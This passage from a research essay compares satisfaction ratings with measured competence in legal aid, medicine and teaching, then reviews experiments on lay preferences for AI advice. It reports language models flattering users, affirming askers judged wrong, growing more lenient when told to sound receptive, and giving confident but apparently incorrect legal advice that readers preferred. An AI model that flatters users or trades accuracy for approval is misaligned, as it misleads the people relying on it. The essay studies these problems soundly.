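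In a much larger study, clients and experts agreed. *Contesting Professionalism* (Moorhead, Sherr and Paterson, 2003) compared solicitors with not-for-profit advice agencies staffed almost entirely by nonlawyers. Both took part in a legal aid pilot from 1997 to 1999, in which 143 organisations advised on matters such as welfare benefits, debt, housing and employment. The nonlawyers were mostly specialists in the work, unlike the advisers in the model client study.

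To measure quality, the researchers posted a questionnaire to 3,052 clients and received 867 usable replies (28%). They also collected advisers' own reports of what clients had gained in 82,705 closed cases, and commissioned a peer review of 718 closed files.

For the peer review they chose seven solicitors from 170 applicants, trained them for two days and had a second reviewer mark about a quarter of the files. The reviewers scored each file on whether the advice was legally correct, whether it was comprehensive and whether it suited the client's instructions, along with other criteria, and then gave an overall mark on a five-point scale:

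| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nonperformance |
| 2 | Inadequate professional services |
| 3 | Threshold competence |
| 4 | Competence plus |
| 5 | Excellence |

According to the Legal Action Group, legal aid in England and Wales still uses a version of this scale, with the numbering reversed so that 1 is excellence. The Legal Aid Agency's *Independent Process Document v.8* reports more than 6,600 peer reviews since 2005.

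Clients and reviewers both preferred the nonlawyers.

| | Nonlawyers | Solicitors |
|---|---|---|
| Clients rating the service excellent or very good | 76% | 70% |
| Clients rating it poor or very poor | 8% | 13% |
| Files marked excellent | 13% | 3% |
| Files marked competence plus | 28% | 21% |
| Files below threshold competence | 25% | 25% |

The case results mostly followed the same pattern. After adjustment for differences between cases, solicitors were about a quarter as likely as nonlawyers to win money for the client in welfare benefits cases, and about half as likely in employment cases. Results in housing cases were mixed.

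The difference in client satisfaction is less certain than the other two. After Moorhead and colleagues controlled for other influences, its p-value was 0.064, which means a gap at least that large would appear about 6% of the time if the two groups satisfied clients equally well. That narrowly misses the usual 5% standard. However, one of their controls was whether the client had gained financially. If better work won more money, and the money made clients happier, this adjustment would have removed part of the effect of better work on client ratings.

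Clients' answers to specific questions also give some support to their judgment. The widest gap was over whether the adviser knew the right people to speak to, with 77% of the nonlawyers' clients giving the top answer and 61% of the solicitors' clients. This question is probably the closest of the ten to a measure of competence. The gap on whether the adviser was there when wanted, which any client can judge, was only 51% to 45% and could easily have been chance. But clients who liked their adviser may have assumed the adviser was well connected.

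Some of the agreement between clients and reviewers may come from how the researchers defined quality. The peer review criteria included how well the adviser communicated and kept the client informed, so the overall mark partly measured service. The reviewers also knew which kind of provider they were marking. All seven were solicitors, so any loyalty to their profession would probably have worked against the nonlawyers.

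Clients and reviewers no longer agree at the bottom of the scale. Solicitors' clients were more likely than nonlawyers' clients to call the service poor or very poor, but the reviewers failed the same share of files in both groups. IAALS's summary of the pilot also reports that the two groups were equally likely to receive failing grades. The nonlawyers' advantage was that they produced more very good work. A funder trying to avoid incompetent advice would have gained little from choosing the group with the happier clients.

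The fourth measure was the pilot's own model client visits to 45 providers. These raised more concerns about the nonlawyers' advice than about the solicitors', although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Moorhead and colleagues explain that the first person a client met at an agency was often a volunteer, whereas the files mostly recorded specialist staff's work.

### Ranking offices and judging single cases

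The pilot compared groups. Ratings can rank two groups correctly and still say nothing about whether a particular client received good advice. Suppose that two offices each handle 100 cases:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound advice, satisfied client | 60 | 42 |
| Sound advice, dissatisfied client | 20 | 18 |
| Bad advice, satisfied client | 15 | 28 |
| Bad advice, dissatisfied client | 5 | 12 |

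Office A gives sound advice to 80 of its 100 clients and satisfies 75. Office B gives sound advice to 60 of its 100 clients and satisfies 70. The ratings correctly rank A above B. Yet within each office, satisfied and dissatisfied clients are equally likely to have received sound advice, at 80% in A and 60% in B. Across both offices, the advice was sound for 70% of satisfied clients and 69% of dissatisfied ones, so knowing that a client was satisfied tells you almost nothing about whether that client's advice was sound.

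This can happen when something about an office affects both its work and its clients' mood. Time is an obvious candidate in the pilot. The nonlawyers usually spent at least two and a half hours more on a comparable case, at about twice the cost, and extra hours let an adviser listen longer and prepare better. But the nonlawyers' files were still better after the researchers controlled for time, so time isn't the whole explanation. Specialisation may also have affected both, by making advisers more confident with clients and more often right.

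Averages can also reveal a real but weak link. A client's rating depends on the adviser, but also on mood, expectations and luck. Over 100 clients, these other influences largely cancel out, so the average has only a tenth of the random variation of a single rating. A small effect of competence could therefore show up in an office's average but be useless for judging any one case.

The pilot's published data can't show whether either of these things happened. Moorhead and colleagues do not match each client's rating to the reviewers' mark on that client's file. The subtraction that worked for the model clients doesn't work here either, because the survey and the peer review used different samples. According to IAALS, the questionnaires covered cases that closed in a single week of August 1999, while the reviewers' files came from larger providers and the whole period of the pilot. Moorhead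 and colleagues thought that clients' views gave very little information about whether advice was correct.

Agreement about two groups is also not strong evidence that ratings can rank providers in general. Even if clients' ratings had nothing to do with competence, they would have favoured the same group as the reviewers half the time. Comparing many offices would be a harder test. The pilot went part of the way by randomly dividing the solicitors into three groups with different contracts. The group paid a fixed sum for a minimum number of cases produced the lowest quality. But Moorhead and colleagues give satisfaction figures only for the solicitors as a whole, so it isn't clear whether that group's clients were also the least satisfied. Another 2003 article, *What clients know*, covers client perspectives and legal competence and would be the natural place to look for a closer comparison.

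Developers of language models use ratings at both levels. Comparing the average ratings of two models is like comparing the two offices, and it could rank the models correctly even if users can't spot errors in single answers. Training with a reward model requires more, because the reward model has to score each response separately. A reward model fitted to the 200 cases above could learn to reward whatever made Office A's clients happier, such as longer conversations. It would have no basis for scoring sound advice above bad advice when both came from the same office and the conversations were equally long.

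## Satisfaction and measured results in medicine and teaching

None of the legal studies collected clients' ratings and then tracked how those clients fared. Researchers can do this more easily in medicine, where death records and hospital bills cover large numbers of people. In education they can do something close to it with exam marks. Results from the two fields conflict, and the conflicts help show when a satisfied person's rating is good evidence.

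### Satisfied patients and the risk of death

The best-known study, *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012), had an alarming result. It used a national US survey that interviews the same people over two years, and covered 51,946 adults who had seen a doctor in the previous year. Four questions asked how often doctors had listened carefully, explained things clearly, shown respect and spent enough time, and a fifth asked for a rating of all their care from 0 to 10, so the score mostly measured service quality. The researchers divided people into four groups by score and compared the groups' use of health care in the following year. They also had death records for 36,428 people, covering 3.9 years on average.

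The most satisfied group cost 8.8% more to treat than the least satisfied group, and their prescription drugs cost 9.1% more. They were about one percentage point more likely to go into hospital. Their risk of dying during the study was 26% higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 53%. These figures are adjusted for age, income, insurance, smoking, reported health and the previous year's use of care.

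Fenton and colleagues suggest that unnecessary treatment may be the reason. Patients often ask for tests and drugs that will do them little good, doctors often agree, and the patients are more satisfied. Any treatment carries some risk, so a doctor who tries hard to please could do harm.

The details only partly fit this explanation. If pleasing patients were dangerous, the risk of death would probably rise with each step up in satisfaction. But in the two middle groups it was only 8% and 2% higher than in the least satisfied group, and either difference could easily be chance. The spending result also depends heavily on the statistical adjustment. Before adjustment, annual spending was $4,729 for the most satisfied group and $4,646 for the least satisfied, a gap of less than 2%.

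The main objection is that the most satisfied patients may have been sicker in ways the survey missed. Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues (2021) point out in *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings* that severely ill people get more attention from doctors and may rate them more highly for it. They are also more likely to die. Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012) also suggested several methodological reasons for the pattern in *Satisfied to Death*, a letter to the journal.

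Fenton and colleagues anticipated this objection. Their most satisfied patients reported better health than the others, and when the researchers left out the 5,754 sickest people, the most satisfied patients' extra risk of death rose from 26% to 44%. This is a fair reply to the simplest version of the objection, but the researchers measured illness by asking people how healthy they felt and whether they had any of eight chronic diseases, which did not include cancer. Someone with recently diagnosed cancer might feel fairly well, see attentive doctors every week and die within three years.

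Sanghavi and colleagues designed a study to avoid this problem. They took a 20% sample of patients in traditional Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, and counted how often these patients received eight services that rarely help, such as prostate cancer tests for men over 75 or early scans for ordinary back pain. They took satisfaction ratings from a separate sample of patients seen by the same 100,743 doctors and other primary care professionals. Because the two samples barely overlapped, the same very ill and grateful patient would rarely account for both a needless test and a high rating.

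Professionals whose patients received more low-value care did not get better ratings. When the researchers sorted them into ten groups by the amount of such care, the average ratings of any two groups differed by at most 0.06 points on a ten-point scale. The exception was waiting time, which patients in the group with the most low-value care rated 0.45 points lower than patients in the group with the least.

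This weakens Fenton and colleagues' explanation, although Sanghavi and colleagues did not study deaths. It also suggests a different weakness in ratings, since patients did not reward needless care but marked it down only for the waiting. Patients cannot easily tell a useless scan from a useful one, but they can tell when an appointment starts late.

### Hospitals with happier patients

Most of the hospital evidence is more favourable to ratings. A literature review by Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues (2014), *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality*, found that better patient experiences were associated with better clinical outcomes, safer hospitals and patients following medical recommendations more closely. According to the review *Elements of patient satisfaction*, Boulding and colleagues found that patients satisfied with their hospital care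 and discharge planning were less likely to be readmitted within 30 days. *The Relationship between Internet Patient Satisfaction Ratings and COVID-19 Outcomes* cites evidence that patient-centred care is associated with lower mortality after a heart attack.

Some of these results contradict Fenton and colleagues' finding on cost. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* describes work by Tsai and colleagues on major operations such as heart bypasses and hip replacements. Medicare paid $2,698 less per patient over 30 days at hospitals with higher satisfaction, mainly because patients needed less care after leaving and fewer returned.

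Ratings and results could agree in hospitals for two plausible reasons. Good communication can improve the result, since a patient who understands the discharge instructions is more likely to take the right pills. A hospital with enough well-organised staff may also answer the call bell sooner and prevent more infections, without either causing the other. *Towards a Quality Care Climate Perspective* (Addo, Mykletun and Olsen, 2026) reviewed studies from 2007 to 2022 on patient experience, patient outcomes and the working climate in hospitals. The working climate is the sort of shared cause that could explain the link. *Association of patient experience and the quality of hospital care* found links with measures such as readmission, but cautions that its data cannot identify a causal relationship. If a shared cause explains the link, hospital averages can be informative even when individual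 ratings are not, as with the two hypothetical advice offices.

Studies that compare ratings with the technical quality of care are less encouraging. Fenton and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which vulnerable older patients' overall ratings of their care were not associated with its technical quality. This is the medical evidence closest to the question about lawyers, because it compares ratings with the quality of the work rather than with later outcomes. Hays, who co-wrote the 2014 review, defends patient surveys on the narrower grounds that patients are the best source of information about communication, courtesy and access to care, and that surveys complement technical measures.

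### Calculus at the Air Force Academy

Patients choose their doctors, and sicker patients may choose differently from healthier ones. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, avoided this kind of selection by studying the United States Air Force Academy, where the registrar assigns students to instructors at random. Their data cover 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007, and their main results concern introductory calculus.

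All calculus instructors used the same syllabus and set the same exam at the same time. They divided the marking by question, with one instructor grading question 1 for every student and another grading question 2, so a lenient instructor could do little to raise their own class's marks. Every student, whatever their major, then had to take further courses that relied on calculus, including engineering. Carrell and West could therefore measure each instructor's effect on students' marks both in calculus and in the later courses.

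This design is stronger than a survey. Students were assigned at random, so one instructor's students should differ from another's only by chance, and better results probably come from the teaching. The later courses were compulsory, so weak students could not disappear from the data by dropping mathematics. The later marks also came from different exams, which the calculus instructor had no opportunity to coach students for. Carrell and West checked whether instructors in the later courses appeared to affect the earlier calculus marks, and found no such effect. Because a real effect is impossible, an apparent one would have been a sign that the assignment was not really random.

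Better instructors raised students' marks slightly, by about 5% of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of instructor quality, both in calculus and in the later courses. But the instructors who raised calculus marks the most were not the ones who raised later marks the most.

| Comparison of instructors' rankings | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Student ratings and calculus results | 0.36 |
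| Student ratings and later results | −0.31 |
| Calculus results and later results | −0.68 |

Students gave higher ratings to instructors who raised their calculus marks and lower ratings to those who improved their results in later courses. The instructor who ranked last for results in later courses came sixth in the student ratings. Senior professors' students did worse in calculus than junior lecturers' students but better afterwards. Carrell and West suggest that less experienced instructors may have taught more closely to the exam, which all instructors saw in advance, while experienced ones taught the subject more broadly. They call this speculation because they did not observe the teaching.

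The last figure in the table, which compares estimates for individual instructors, probably exaggerates how opposed the two kinds of teaching are. The variances and covariance that Carrell and West report for instructors as a whole imply a correlation of only about −0.15, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence on ratings is firmer. Higher scores on all six reported rating questions went with better calculus results and worse later results, although the link with later results was significant only at the 10% level for three of the questions. It is safer to conclude that ratings failed to identify the instructors with lasting benefits than that good teaching makes students unhappy.

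Satisfaction and measured results also differed in a study of a veterinary school. *Student evaluations of teaching do not reflect student learning* found that courses that gave more A grades received better ratings (a correlation of 0.38), but better-rated courses had slightly lower scores on an independent test of learning (−0.18).

### Ninety-seven studies of student ratings

For decades, researchers thought students could identify good teaching fairly well. In 1981 Cohen combined studies of courses split into sections, each with a different instructor but all taking the same exam. Sections with better-rated instructors tended to do better on the exam, with an average correlation of 0.43.

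Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, argue that this figure came from small studies. Many had ten sections or fewer, and with so few classes, the correlation can vary widely by chance. Two studies that Bendig published in 1953, each with five sections, found correlations of 0.89 and −0.80. Only large correlations reach statistical significance in small studies, and journals prefer significant results, so published small studies tend to overstate the link.

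Uttl and colleagues collected 97 studies and found an average correlation of 0.23 between professors' ratings and how much their students learned. Correcting for bias from small studies reduced it to 0.12. In the 34 studies that controlled for students' earlier learning or ability, the corrected correlation was −0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.07. Uttl and colleagues conclude that students do not learn more from highly rated professors.

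This conclusion needs some qualification, because even perfect ratings would not produce a high correlation in studies like these. At the Air Force Academy, the typical difference between instructors was 0.05 standard deviations in students' marks. The average mark of a class of 20 varies by about 0.22 standard deviations through the luck of which students are in it. If ratings measured each instructor's true effect without error, their correlation with class averages would be

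0.05 / √(0.05² + 0.22²) ≈ 0.22

The maximum possible correlation is probably higher in other studies, because instructors elsewhere may differ more and controlling for students' ability removes some of the luck. But if the maximum is 0.22, a correlation of 0.12 is weaker evidence against student ratings than it would be if the maximum were 1. A low maximum is a less convincing explanation for the estimate from studies that controlled for ability, since even the top of its range is only 0.07.

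Some later researchers have not accepted that ratings are uninformative. *Students' Evaluation of Teaching and Their Academic Achievement* (Sánchez, Gilar-Corbi and colleagues, 2020) describes the correlations found in the meta-analyses as small to medium. It also separates differences between classes from differences between students in the same class, which an analysis of class averages cannot do.

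The validity of student ratings may also depend on what students are asked to rate. In *The validity of student ratings of teaching quality*, Senden, Nilsen and Teig (2023) found that school pupils' ratings of classroom management were associated with achievement in every group, while ratings of other aspects of teaching gave mixed results. One possible reason is that pupils can see whether a lesson is orderly. *Student Perceptions of Secondary Education Teaching Effectiveness* cites earlier work suggesting that student ratings may be useful for assessing classroom teaching methods but inaccurate for assessing a teacher's knowledge or planning.

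### When ratings follow results

Ratings seem to match results most closely when raters see the result soon, can compare alternatives and answer a question about something they observed. This is an interpretation of the pattern, since no study described here deliberately varied these conditions.

The calculus study gives the best evidence about timing. When students rated their instructors, they had a fair idea of how they were doing in calculus but could not yet know how they would do in engineering. Their ratings partly tracked their calculus results but did not predict their engineering results. Early results can therefore mislead, since students who judged their instructors by the marks they could see were relying on a poor guide to what they had learned.

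Waiting times and orderly classrooms support the condition about observation. *Let Us Take It into Our Own Hands*, a study of patient experience, similarly distinguishes experience, which is what happened from the patient's point of view, from satisfaction, which is likely to reflect what the patient expected. A patient can answer "Did the doctor explain the side effects?" by remembering an event, but answering "How good was your care?" also requires a judgment about medicine.

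The evidence that comparison helps is the weakest. Students at the Academy had several instructors at once, but this did not help them judge the teaching. They were comparing a calculus instructor with, for example, a chemistry instructor, and could not know how another calculus class would have prepared them for engineering. A comparison is probably useful only if it involves the same problem and a difference the rater can see.

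Timing is the first difficulty in the tenant's case. A tenant who fills in a satisfaction form at the end of the visit to the advice office does so two weeks before the missed deadline and even longer before the hearing. Waiting until after the hearing would help, but the tenant might then blame the judge or the landlord's lawyer. Early results can be as misleading in law as in calculus. An injury claimant who accepts a quick settlement sees the cheque but doesn't see the larger sum that a more patient lawyer might have won.

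The tenant also has no second opinion to compare the advice with, and the condition about observation holds only for the adviser's manner, not for the quality of the advice. By contrast, someone who asks for help with a delayed benefit claim will usually know within weeks whether the money has arrived, and businesses that use lawyers regularly can compare results across many cases. Their ratings should be a better measure of competence than the tenant's, particularly if they give them after the money arrives or the case ends.

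## Experiments on which advice lay readers prefer

The tenant's rating of the adviser reflects the legal advice, the listening, the wait and how worried the tenant was on arrival. Experiments can separate some of these influences. Researchers write versions of the same advice that differ in source, tone or content, assign readers to them at random and ask which they would trust or follow. Many recent experiments of this kind involve AI, and most of those concern personal or medical advice. The one closest to the tenant's problem compares a language model with lawyers.

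### ChatGPT and three lawyers

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, prepared 18 short problems in UK traffic, planning and property law, modelled on questions that people had asked on Reddit. Three lawyers, each an expert in one of these fields, and ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, wrote advice on them. In the first experiment, 100 people in the UK read nine answers from each source and rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice. Half of them saw each answer labelled as written by a lawyer or by a language model. A second experiment repeated the unlabelled version with 78 new people.

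| Average willingness to act | ChatGPT | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Source hidden, first experiment | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source hidden, second experiment | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| Source disclosed | 7.42 | 7.30 |

Readers who didn't know the source were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice than on the lawyers'. The gap was half a point or less, but it was fairly consistent. If people's individual gaps follow a bell curve, about 71% of readers in the first experiment and 64% in the second gave ChatGPT the higher average. Among readers who knew the source, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. The labels seem to have helped the lawyers more than they helped ChatGPT, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have felt they ought to trust a lawyer.

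In a third experiment, 110 other people guessed who had written each answer. Given one answer from each source, they had a 59% chance of ranking the lawyer's answer as more likely to be by a lawyer, compared with 50% for random guessing. The readers in the first two experiments may therefore have had a faint idea of the source even without a label.

The lawyers' answers averaged 170 words and ChatGPT's averaged 124, so readers weren't simply preferring longer answers. ChatGPT's answers were also harder to read, averaging 72 on the Lix index against 57 for the lawyers'. The index rises with longer sentences and more long words, and a score of 50 is difficult and 60 very difficult. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have mistaken complexity for quality. They also point out that lawyers tend to hedge, while language models' answers often sound confident. The experiments can't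 show which of these differences mattered.

Nobody checked whether the advice was correct, so the study shows that readers preferred ChatGPT's answers but not whether those answers were legally better. Some of the published examples give reason to doubt that they were. One asker's father had received a ticket under what the asker called the "Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeated this name and said the section cited banned causing an unnecessary obstruction. The lawyer presumed that the ticket referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, where the section with the same number covers breaches of traffic orders for particular roads.

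Another asker's council had rejected a coloured metal fence, and ChatGPT recommended complying. The lawyer replied that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. If the lawyer was right, an asker who followed ChatGPT might have given up the fence unnecessarily, and a reader who knew no planning law could not have seen this.

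A preference for wrong advice does less harm if people check the advice before acting on it. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined Reddit posts about legal advice from AI and found that only 17.3% mentioned checking the advice independently, while 13.1% documented wrong or invented law. People who post about their experience are not typical users, and some may check without saying so, but these figures don't suggest that checking is routine.

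### The same verdict in a different manner

Experiments on AI advice often mix the adviser's manner with agreement. Interpersonal manner includes warmth and engagement, while agreement is part of the advice's content. Suppose the tenant says that no rent is due because the landlord neglected repairs. A warm adviser says how stressful this must be. An engaged adviser shows that they have understood the point about repairs, then explains why it may not excuse the arrears. An agreeable adviser says the tenant is right, which is sycophancy if the tenant is wrong.

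Psychologists call the engaged style conversational receptiveness, which means using language that shows a willingness to consider the other person's view, for example by acknowledging it or pointing out common ground, whether or not the speaker agrees. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers prefer this style when the conclusion stays the same. They used posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each original reply, written by a person or a language model, said the asker was in the wrong. A language model then rewrote the reply to be more receptive while keeping that verdict. When the researchers checked a larger set of rewritten human comments, 97.9% had kept the original verdict.

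Two hundred people each read five posts and compared the original reply with its rewrite, without knowing which was which. On a seven-point scale, they rated rewrites of human comments 1.50 points higher in quality than the originals. For replies originally written by a model, the gain was only 0.13 points, though still statistically significant. Participants also thought the asker would be more likely to listen to the rewrite, and said they would rather take their own problems to its author.

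The two gains probably differ because the models' original advice was already much more receptive than the human advice. Human comments on the forum can be harsh, or little more than a verdict, so part of the 1.50-point gain comes from making blunt comments civil. A lawyer's letter is usually civil already, so rewriting it might gain less.

Sympathy for the asker, and a wish to see them judged more softly, doesn't explain why readers preferred the rewrites. Participants thought the asker was in the wrong 62% of the time, and in those cases the rewrites of human comments gained even more, at 1.66 points. Length doesn't explain the preference either, since those rewrites were only 6.5 words longer on average. Isley and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrites may also have been more fluent. The participants were onlookers, and people may react differently when they are the ones being criticised.

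The experiment shows that readers can favor advice for how it is given, even when the conclusion is the same. That preference is sensible when both answers are equally correct.

However, manner and substance can be hard to separate. Isley and colleagues also instructed two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, to be more receptive, and tested whether this changed their verdicts. They gave each model the same conflict twice, once as the asker told it and once in a neutral third-person version, and compared how much blame the asker received. A score of 0.5 means the asker's telling made no difference on average, and a higher score means the model was more lenient towards an asker who told their own story. With the instruction, Claude's score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini's from 0.49 to 0.54.

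A two-step method avoided this. The model wrote its answer first and then revised only the manner. The scores stayed at 0.48 for Claude and 0.50 for Gemini, while both became much more receptive. Pressure to sound receptive therefore changed the verdicts unless the model had already written its answer. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, a review by Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that training models to sound warmer has had a similar side effect on accuracy.

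### Advice that takes the asker's side

The best-known experiments on agreement also drew on r/AmITheAsshole. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested 11 language models on 11,587 prompts and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% figure appears to be an average gap in percentage points across three sets of prompts, not a ratio. In one set, taken from the forum, every asker had been judged to be in the wrong, so the human rate was zero by definition. The models affirmed the asker in 51% of these cases. In another set, people described harmful or dishonest plans, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work, and the models affirmed 47% of them.

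The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments, with plans recorded in advance, on a total of 2,405 participants. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts where the forum had blamed the asker, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight turns. The table shows how many points an endorsing reply raised or lowered ratings on seven-point scales, compared with a critical one.

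| | Imagined conflict, tone also varied | Imagined conflict, stated source also varied | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

Participants who read an endorsing reply were more certain they had been right and less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. When they wrote a message to the other person, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read criticism. Yet participants thought the endorsing reply was better, trusted its source more and were more willing to use that source again.

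Replies were assigned at random, so these differences are good evidence that agreement itself raises ratings. It is less clear whether the participants who received agreeing replies were also misled. In the imagined conflicts, that depends on whether the forum's judgment was right, and in the real ones, the only account of what happened was the participant's own.

The experiments also had no neutral reply, so some of the gap in willingness to repair may have come from criticism making people more contrite rather than endorsement making them less so. In one study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either an agreeing or a neutral AI. After a single conversation, those with the agreeing AI were no more likely to blame the other person and no worse at taking that person's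 perspective. Blame and willingness to apologise are different measures, but the result suggests that the effects of agreement look larger when it is compared with criticism.

### Warmth or agreement

An agreeing answer often sounds warm as well, so readers could be rewarding either. The first of the three experiments by Cheng and colleagues separated the two and found that agreement mattered much more to its participants than warmth. Each participant read an endorsing or critical reply, written in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no significant difference to how they rated the reply's quality, how strongly they believed they were right or how willing they were to repair the conflict. It affected only their trust in the adviser's integrity, where warmth reduced the advantage of endorsement.

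The main studies by Ibrahim and colleagues compared an AI that agreed with the user, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged the user's views. All three had the same instructions about tone. After 500 people had tried all three without labels, 54.6% said they would most want to continue talking to the agreeing one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging version were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. In a three-week study, people with an agreeing AI continued to find it more helpful than people with a neutral one found theirs, and they intended more strongly to act on its advice.

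In another of these studies, 391 people rated an agreeing or neutral AI on several kinds of support. The agreeing AI scored higher on emotional support, validation and certainty about next steps, but not significantly higher on practical information or new perspectives. Users could apparently tell that they had been comforted more than informed, but a record of which AI they chose would not show this.

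Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, instructed a model to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. On factual questions where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, this version's final answer was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the same model without the instruction. Separately, 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the model. On a five-point scale, satisfaction averaged 3.76 with the accuracy-first version and 4.41 with the ordinary one, and people also found the accuracy-first version less respectful.

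The accuracy test used different questions from the discussions, so these participants weren't rejecting correct answers. Naveed and Fain also didn't separate disagreement from tone, so the version they called objective may simply have sounded cold. Their other two versions, which they instructed to be sycophantic, did no better with users than the ordinary model. That model already agreed with users' stated views 72–80% of the time on tests where 50% would be neutral, so the sycophantic versions may have had little more approval to gain.

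Too much praise can make agreement less convincing. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss driverless cars with a chatbot that either adopted their opinion or stayed balanced, and either praised them or kept a neutral tone. With praise, people found the agreeing chatbot less authentic than the balanced one (3.55 against 4.03 on a seven-point scale). Without praise, they found it more authentic (4.09 against 3.71). Trust followed the same pattern. Participants rated the two tones almost equally complimentary (4.97 and 4.81), so the finding needs replicating. If it holds, agreement is most persuasive in a professional tone, which legal advice usually has.

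### When readers notice that advice is wrong

None of these experiments varied whether the advice was factually correct, but some experiments in medicine have. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 chatbot answers, five of them inaccurate, about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. The answers also differed in whether they sounded confident or tentative and whether they carried a disclaimer. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their trust in the inaccurate answers about two points lower than in the accurate ones. Tone made little difference to their trust.

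This result favours lay judgment, since on average 75% of participants considered an accurate answer accurate and only 23% thought the same of an inaccurate one. But some of the errors were easy to spot. Only 11% believed an answer that said heartburn is never dangerous and the user should just ignore it, while 36% believed one that suggested a headache with disturbed vision was "probably just eye strain or dehydration". The two inaccurate answers with tentative wording convinced more people (27% and 36%) than the three with confident wording (11–22%). Hedging may make bad advice more plausible, or those two errors may have been subtler.

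The design can't settle this, because Denecke and Gabarron did not test every combination of accuracy and tone for each illness. All participants also saw the answers in the same order, and the researchers decided which answers were accurate without asking a clinician. They compared confident and tentative tones rather than warm and curt ones.

Other experiments have produced conflicting evidence on how well lay readers judge medical answers. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) showed people a mixture of doctors' answers, accurate AI answers and inaccurate AI answers, and concluded that they regarded AI answers as no less valid than doctors', despite low accuracy. By contrast, a patient panel in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages* did distinguish between doctors' and a chatbot's replies to messages from cancer patients. The panel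 found the replies about equally trustworthy when they gave general information, but when they concerned medical decisions, 49% of the ratings for the chatbot's replies were "slightly trustworthy" or "not trustworthy at all", compared with 7% for the doctors'.

Sycophancy can lose people's trust if they can see that it leads to wrong answers. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), participants did a factual task in three parts with either the standard ChatGPT or a sycophantic version. Throughout the task, 47 people used the standard version and followed its answers, but only 29 did so with the sycophantic one. The sycophantic version's users also said they trusted language models less afterwards. In a personal conflict there is usually no answer to look up, which may be why agreement did so much better there. A tenant who asks an AI whether a defence is any good usually can't easily look up the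 answer either, and probably hopes to hear that the defence is good.

### A two-by-two test for legal advice

No experiment appears to have varied correctness and manner independently in legal advice. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) varied a chatbot's warmth and competence in combination, but its topics were biology, US history, lifestyle and relationships. A legal version would need four answers to each question. For the tenant's court papers, they could be:

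| | Says a written reply is due within two weeks (correct) | Says nothing needs doing before the hearing (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | A | B |
| Curt | C | D |

Housing lawyers would write the two curt answers. A second writer would write the warm versions, and the lawyers would confirm that the legal content hadn't changed. All four answers should be similar in length, reading difficulty and expressed confidence, so that differences in these couldn't explain the result, as they might in the comparison of ChatGPT with lawyers.

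One group of readers would rate a single answer each, as a client does. If the wrong answers score as well as the correct ones, these readers can't see the error. Another group would choose between two answers, as people do when they produce preference data. Answers A and B differ only in correctness, so the share of readers who choose A over B would give a direct estimate of a, the weight on competence in the earlier formula. Answers A and C differ only in manner, so the share who choose A over C would give a direct estimate of b, the weight on manner.

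Suppose 55% choose A over B and 75% choose A over C. Then

a = ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

b = ln(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 1.10

The formula then predicts that about 71% of readers would choose B, the warm but wrong answer, over C, the curt but correct one. Asking readers to choose between B and C would test this prediction, which could fail if, for example, people read unfriendly answers more critically than friendly ones.

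The experiment would need many legal problems and more than one kind of mistake, since readers in the medical study caught some errors far more often than others. It would also need many readers, because reliably telling a true rate of 55% from 50% takes about 800 independent choices. The true rate could easily be that close to 50% for an error as well hidden as the tenant's deadline.

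## How much accuracy counts in large sets of user preferences

Existing user votes give rough estimates of the two weights that the experiment would measure. Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, is a website where anyone can type a question and get answers from two AI models picked at random. Users can vote for one answer, declare a tie or reject both as bad, and they see the models' names only after voting. Arena turns the votes into a public ranking and releases some of the data.

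Counting votes alone can't show how much accuracy matters, because a stronger model's answers may be more accurate, longer and better laid out, and a vote for it could be a response to any of these. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) separated these effects statistically in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, using 128,317 English-language comparisons from mid-2024 and mid-2025.

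### Separating accuracy from length and style

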